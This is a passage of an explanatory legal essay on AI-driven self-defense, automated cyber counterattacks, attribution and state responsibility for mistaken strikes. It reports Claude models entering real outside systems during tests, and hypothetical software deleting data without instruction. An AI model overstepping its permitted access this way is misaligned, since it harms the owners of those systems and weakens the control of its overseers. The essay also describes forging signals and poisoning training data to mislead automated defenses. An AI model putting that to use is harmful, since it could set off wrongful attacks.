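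The danger grows if both sides have such systems. Suppose State A's software traces an attack to a server in State B and disables it. State B's software treats the loss of the server as an attack and disables something more important in State A. Each program classes its own response as defensive, and the exchange could become an armed conflict before either government knows about it. Deeks and colleagues compare this to the stock market crash of May 2010, in which automatic trading programs reacted to one another. US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall.

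An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some of the worst trades afterward. States have no equivalent of that pause, because no authority can stop the software of two hostile governments. An explosion in a power station also can't be undone.

Deeks and colleagues propose that an automatic response have the smallest effect needed to halt the attack until a person can assess the situation. They also propose an alarm, for instance when exchanges with another system start to escalate rapidly. Political and military leaders would then decide whether to launch a wider counterattack, even where the law of self-defense might permit one.

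This is a sensible rule, but the smallest effect that stops an attack could still be large. Stopping it might mean disabling a computer that also runs a foreign port. A fixed limit would be safer. The software could defend its own network freely but would need a person's approval to damage anything abroad. However, the attack could do harm while officials decided, and that harm may be too great for a government that expects a cyberattack to kill people within seconds.

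A state must also decide what it needs to know before it switches such a system on. It could insist on predicting every step, but Deeks and colleagues think this is probably possible only with preprogrammed rules. Or it could accept that a learning system will do unexpected things, and require confidence that its actions will always stay within the law. They call this focusing on reliability instead of predictability. They think it might be acceptable, but the state might still be unable to explain what its system had done. This is another reason they favor minimal defensive actions, which are easier to predict.

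Reliability of this kind is hard to achieve because lawyers disagree about what proportionality requires. Engineers can more easily enforce a technical limit, such as a list of networks that the software may enter. Lawyers would then have to make that limit narrow enough that any action within it is lawful. Even technical limits can fail. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, although these intrusions were not uses of force.

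### What governments have accepted

A human veto has mattered in a nuclear crisis before. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and its crew, out of contact with Soviet command for two days, thought the Americans were trying to kill them. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent to a launch because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. Under Soviet rules, his refusal was enough to stop the launch. Leys's 2020 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* opens with this story.

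Governments have made their strongest promises of human control about nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, so it covered advice as well as the launch itself. China did not endorse it. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention advice.

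Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would extend well beyond nuclear weapons, but it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Involvement is also a low standard, since the staff who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would have met it.

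Cyber defenses have received less attention. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not apply to cyber systems. Deeks and colleagues noted that this left the US military freer to develop cyber weapons for automatic self-defense. A revised directive in January 2023 kept the exclusion.

Leys criticized the 2012 directive for ignoring the law on the resort to force, and found the same omission in papers that the United States, Russia and China submitted to international talks on autonomous weapons. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), gaps in the governance of military AI persist because there is no single authority, which leaves some uses under several frameworks and others under none. An adviser reviewing an American hack-back system could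 not rely on the directive to require a person's approval for a counterattack, and would have to write that requirement into the system's own rules.

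## Identifying the attacker, justifying the response and answering for mistakes

Whoever approves a counterattack must first identify the attacker, who may have made the evidence point to someone else. Deeks and colleagues foresee an aggressor attacking through a third state so that the victim's automated defense strikes back at the wrong country.

To make this more likely, the aggressor could also feed the system false signals. It could fake communications that suggest both countries are preparing for war, forge video and audio recordings, and use bots to fill social media with talk of conflict. Suppose the victim's system starts with a 5% chance that the third state is planning an attack. It then picks up three signals, each four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. A system that treats the signals as independent will raise its estimate to 77%. But if the aggressor forged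 all three, they provide no evidence of an attack, and the chance is still about 5%.

Militaries have long disguised themselves as someone else. Deeks and colleagues expect machine learning to make the tactic more common and more effective. An aggressor with a copy of the victim's software could test forgeries in private until one worked. The simplest protection is to telephone the government of the state that appears responsible before striking back, but an automatic counterattack leaves no time for a call.

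### The server farm

Attribution, which means establishing who is behind an attack, can be slow even without such tricks. South Korea took several weeks to attribute the 2010 sinking of one of its warships to North Korea. In a cyberattack, investigators can take the malicious software apart and look for clues, such as the language its programmers used or code they had used before, but the programmers may have planted those clues. Even a victim that obtains the attacker's algorithm may be unable to tell whether the attack was deliberate, because an aggressor can hide its intentions in the code and then claim it was an accident.

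Deeks and colleagues explore the problem with an example. Explosions in State B's power stations and military installations have killed people, and State B has traced them to code running on servers in State A. The two countries dislike each other. State A denies having written or controlled the code, and State B cannot prove otherwise. The code may be the work of a third state, or of an armed group based in one, but State A refuses to shut it down. Deeks and colleagues ask whether State B may fire a missile at the server farm if it cannot contain the damage in any other way.

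The closest comparison is with armed groups. The United States, the United Kingdom and some other states argue that a victim may defend itself against a group on another state's territory even if that state was not responsible for the attack. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes the controversial "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which allows the victim to act without the territorial state's consent if that state will not or cannot deal with the threat. State A is clearly unwilling. But governments that rely on the doctrine have recognized that they must identify the group they are fighting, and State B cannot identify its attacker.

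State B's best argument is that self-defense depends on the victim's need to stop an attack, whoever launched it, and the code is still killing people. At most, this justifies stopping the code. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a victim in this position may be able to halt the attack but not take further measures that would otherwise be proportionate. For example, State B could not bomb State A's military headquarters to prevent another attack, because it has not shown that State A carried out this one. In the 2003 case about the mined American warship, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible and found the evidence inconclusive.

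Even a missile aimed only at the servers might be unlawful. If copies of the code are running elsewhere, destroying the building will not stop the attack, so the strike would be hard to justify as necessary. Disabling the servers remotely might work just as well and kill no one. State B may also have a claim against State A that does not depend on who wrote the code. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate other states' rights. If State A is breaching that duty, State B could respond with countermeasures short of force.

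Deeks and colleagues ask, without answering, whether special limits should apply to self-defense against an unknown attacker. State B should at least consider why the code is running in State A, because an aggressor that wanted to set two states against each other would choose hostile neighbors.

### Explaining the decision

A state that fires a missile will have to justify it to the Security Council, its allies, other governments and the public at home and abroad. In a few cases it may have to defend itself before the International Court of Justice. Deeks and colleagues predict that no one will accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as an explanation. Governments already withhold much of their reasoning to protect their spies and methods of interception, but a government that relies on a black-box system may be unable to explain its decision even if it wants to.

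Deeks, Lubell and Murray think openness can help a state persuade others, and give the example of Israel's 2007 strike on al-Kibar, a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. The example is imperfect because Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018. American officials released the evidence, including photographs, in 2008. But other governments could examine the photographs themselves, which they cannot do with a probability from a secret model.

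Deeks and colleagues also argue that an algorithm could make a decision easier to explain. A state that tests its system properly must work out how the system weighs evidence, and can then give a fuller account than an official who cites "experience" or "intuition". This is easiest with a simple statistical model, whose weights people can read. With a large language model, the advantage comes from keeping records. If a government has saved the exact model, instructions and intelligence reports, investigators can remove one report, run the system again many times and see how often the recommendation changes, whereas they cannot rerun a minister's decision. However, the records are useful only if the government keeps them and lets someone outside the chain of command see them.

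Parliaments have a particular interest in those records. Deeks and colleagues fear that opaque systems will weaken both parliaments and members of the public who might oppose a conflict. They urge the public to make its views known while governments are still developing the tools. A parliament that cannot vote on each automatic response could still vote beforehand on what the system may do and require a report each time the system acts.

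### Who answers for an algorithm

Deeks and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for its algorithm as it is for its human agents, including agents who exceed their orders. A government whose system attacks the wrong country could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable. Otherwise, governments could escape international law by handing their decisions to software.

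Writers on autonomous weapons have reached similar conclusions. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes treating weapons that can rewrite their own operating rules as agents of the state, much like its official organs. Gaeta, writing about individual criminal responsibility, argues that the person who uses an intelligent weapon carries out the attack, even if the weapon hits something the user did not intend.

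Deeks and colleagues add that states have due diligence duties. Before using such an algorithm, a state must test it and assess its likely effects. The state must know how accurate the algorithm is, what its limits are and whether it is fit to make decisions or only to inform them. The state must keep overseeing the algorithm once it is in use.

But Deeks, Lubell and Murray concede in a footnote that due diligence concerns the process, not the outcome, so an algorithm may "get it wrong" without making the state legally responsible. This is in tension with their claim that a state cannot escape responsibility by using an algorithm. The two statements are compatible if the algorithm's act always counts as the state's own but is not always unlawful, but someone still has to show that a careful mistake is lawful. The ban on force does not mention care, and they do not explain why it should work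 like a duty of due diligence.

### Standards for a mistaken strike

Deeks took up this gap in a later article of her own. She asked what standard of care applies, meaning how much effort a state must make to get the facts right for the law to excuse a mistaken use of force. She found little scholarship on this question for human decisions and apparently none for AI.

The law could impose strict liability, making a mistaken use of force unlawful however careful the state was. The wording of Article 51 supports this, since it allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", not if a state reasonably believes that one has occurred. Alternatively, the law could excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, judges a state's decision by the information it had at the time.

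The main precedent is from 1988, when the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter jet. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and seven other states, including Britain, France and Brazil, seemed to agree. Iran said that a mistake would not have made the act "any less unlawful". A single disputed incident is weak support for a general rule. Marko Milanovic, the scholar who has studied the question most closely, tentatively supports an excuse only for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. That describes the situation of a captain with minutes to identify an aircraft much better than that of a defense ministry that spends years building an automatic system.

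Deeks tentatively adopts the standard of an honest and reasonable mistake. For AI, she thinks a reasonable state would use enough good data, test the system thoroughly in development and in realistic conditions, and review whether it can comply with the law of armed conflict. She would also have the state demand very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and pit it against a rival system. If governments think this is more than reasonableness requires, she proposes that they adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that includes the same checks.

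She applies the standards to a hypothetical fleet of armed underwater vehicles. State A has put them through its normal tests and leaves them at sea indefinitely, programmed to fire missiles if they detect an attack or an imminent threat. Two of State B's warships cross State A's territorial waters peacefully, as international law allows. The vehicles malfunction, classify the ships as an imminent threat and sink them.

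| Standard | What decides the case | Result for State A |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whether State B was really attacking or about to attack | Unlawful |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Whether State A can prove that it built, tested and used the vehicles reasonably | Possibly lawful |
| Abundance of caution | Whether State A also made the extra checks | Probably unlawful, because the checks should have exposed the fault |

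State A might struggle to meet even the middle standard. Foreign warships often pass peacefully through territorial waters, so a test program that left out this situation, or failed to notice that the vehicles mishandled it, was hardly reasonable. If State A's engineers cannot discover why the vehicles failed, they can still produce their test records but will find it harder to show that no reasonable test would have caught the fault. Deeks adds that a reasonable state would switch the fleet off at once, and that State A might owe compensation even if its mistake was excusable. The United States eventually paid compensation for the airliner without admitting liability.

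In her next scenario, State B corrupts the data used to train State A's vehicles. The vehicles mistake a State C cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack, and fire on both the ship and a naval center in State C. If State B corrupted the data before State A tested the vehicles, reasonable tests should have revealed the problem, so State A is probably responsible. If State B hacked well-protected vehicles after the tests, State A has a better defense. State B's responsibility depends largely on whether it could foresee that the vehicles might fire missiles. The same reasoning suggests that an aggressor that tricks a defense system into striking a third state, as in the deception described earlier, should not escape blame merely because someone else's missile did the damage.

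State C may want to strike back, but if it believes State A's explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary. State A would therefore have to contact State C immediately and perhaps let it examine the evidence of tampering, which is hard for a government that will not even admit to using such systems.

In the last scenario, which involves no sabotage, State A's underwater vehicles approach State B's and use sonar to study them. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, State A's fire warning shots in response, and State B's sink them. Neither state programmed an obvious violation of the law. Deeks concludes that both states acted unreasonably because they failed to foresee that their vehicles might meet. In 2015 such an encounter might have counted as unforeseeable, which would have excused both states, but she thinks too many states now use underwater vehicles for that excuse to work.

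### Breaking the ban on force by accident

Deeks's standards apply to a state that believed it was defending itself. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state can break the ban on force without meaning to use force. Most writers think intention is required, though they define it differently. Some require an intention to hit the particular target. Most who have studied the question closely require an intention to use force against the particular state. Under the broadest view, an intention to use force against anyone is enough. If State A fires a missile at State B and hits State C by mistake, the strike on State C breaks the ban only under the broadest view. If a malfunction launches the missile, State A does not break the ban under any of these views.

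The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, does not settle whether the ban on force covers only intentional acts. Supporters of an intention requirement cite it because the pilots had an outdated map, and China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty but did not say that the United States had broken the ban. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. Their statements are weak evidence, especially Russia's, because Russia considered the whole NATO campaign a violation of the Charter.

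Buchan has better evidence in recent government statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union counts effects that were "expected". According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), Estonia, France and the United States also look mainly at consequences. None of the statements Buchan examined requires intention, although the United States listed it in 2012 as one relevant factor. But a government that leaves intention out of a statement has not necessarily rejected it, and these statements concern only cyber operations.

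Buchan would limit responsibility through causation. A state would be responsible only for force that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state could have foreseen. For example, if a state's surveillance drone crashes in another country and kills people, the state has broken the ban on force if the drone crashed in a predicted storm, but not if good weather had been forecast and freak weather brought it down. A state that deploys a poorly tested AI system is responsible for almost anything the system does, because it had no good reason to expect the system to behave differently. Interference by hackers excuses the state only if it was also unforeseeable.

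Buchan also considers a case in which a state sends software to copy another state's data, and the software deletes the data or shuts down the network without being instructed to. He would hold the state responsible if it deployed the software without reasonable confidence in how it would behave. He thought the technology was not yet this advanced, but the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during tests suggest it is closer than he assumed.

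Buchan's standard and Deeks's will often lead to the same result, since both depend heavily on testing. They differ when a state has been careful but knows that some risk remains. Suppose excellent tests show that State A's vehicles will wrongly attack one in every 1,000 peaceful warships they meet. If they meet 1,000 such ships, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63%. Under Deeks's basic standard, State A might argue that it did everything a reasonable state would do. That argument would fail under Buchan's standard, because a reasonable state would have foreseen the attack. Skipping the tests would not help State A either, because Buchan's standard depends on what a reasonable state would have known. Buchan's approach is more convincing for a system that may stay at sea for years, because small risks add up and the victims had no say in accepting them.

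### If the reasons for a decision do not matter

Katie Johnston makes a more basic objection in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), which also contains the articles by Buchan and Roscini. She argues that AI makes little difference to the law on the resort to force, because how or why a state decided to use force does not matter under that law. The definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention. A missile that sinks a warship does the same damage whether a person or a machine launched it, and whether or not the launch was a mistake. Johnston accepts that AI raises questions about imminence, and that the rules for attributing acts to a state will matter a great deal. But she thinks the standards in the law on the resort to force should not be changed in anticipation of those questions.

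The argument about the victim's position is persuasive. When the underwater vehicles sink State B's ships, State B has suffered serious force, however carefully State A tested them. But if State A has admitted the malfunction and switched off the vehicles, State B may have no right to strike back, because force is no longer necessary.

The decision process is harder to ignore when a state claims that an attack was imminent. Because no attack had occurred, others can judge the claim only by the evidence the state had. If that evidence was a forecast, they need to know how reliable the forecasting system was. Necessity raises a similar problem, since a government must judge whether peaceful measures would work before it can know.

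If Johnston is right, much of the 2019 analysis still holds. A state would still answer for its algorithm, and would still need to identify its attacker and show that force was necessary and proportionate. Human approval and good records would remain sensible precautions. So would testing, which would matter even more because it reduces the risk of a mistaken strike, and the law would not excuse such a strike however careful the state had been. Deeks and colleagues would mainly have to give up the concession in the footnote. They also could not derive a duty to test or explain an algorithm from the law on the resort to force itself, so they would have to find it elsewhere in international law or defend it as good policy.
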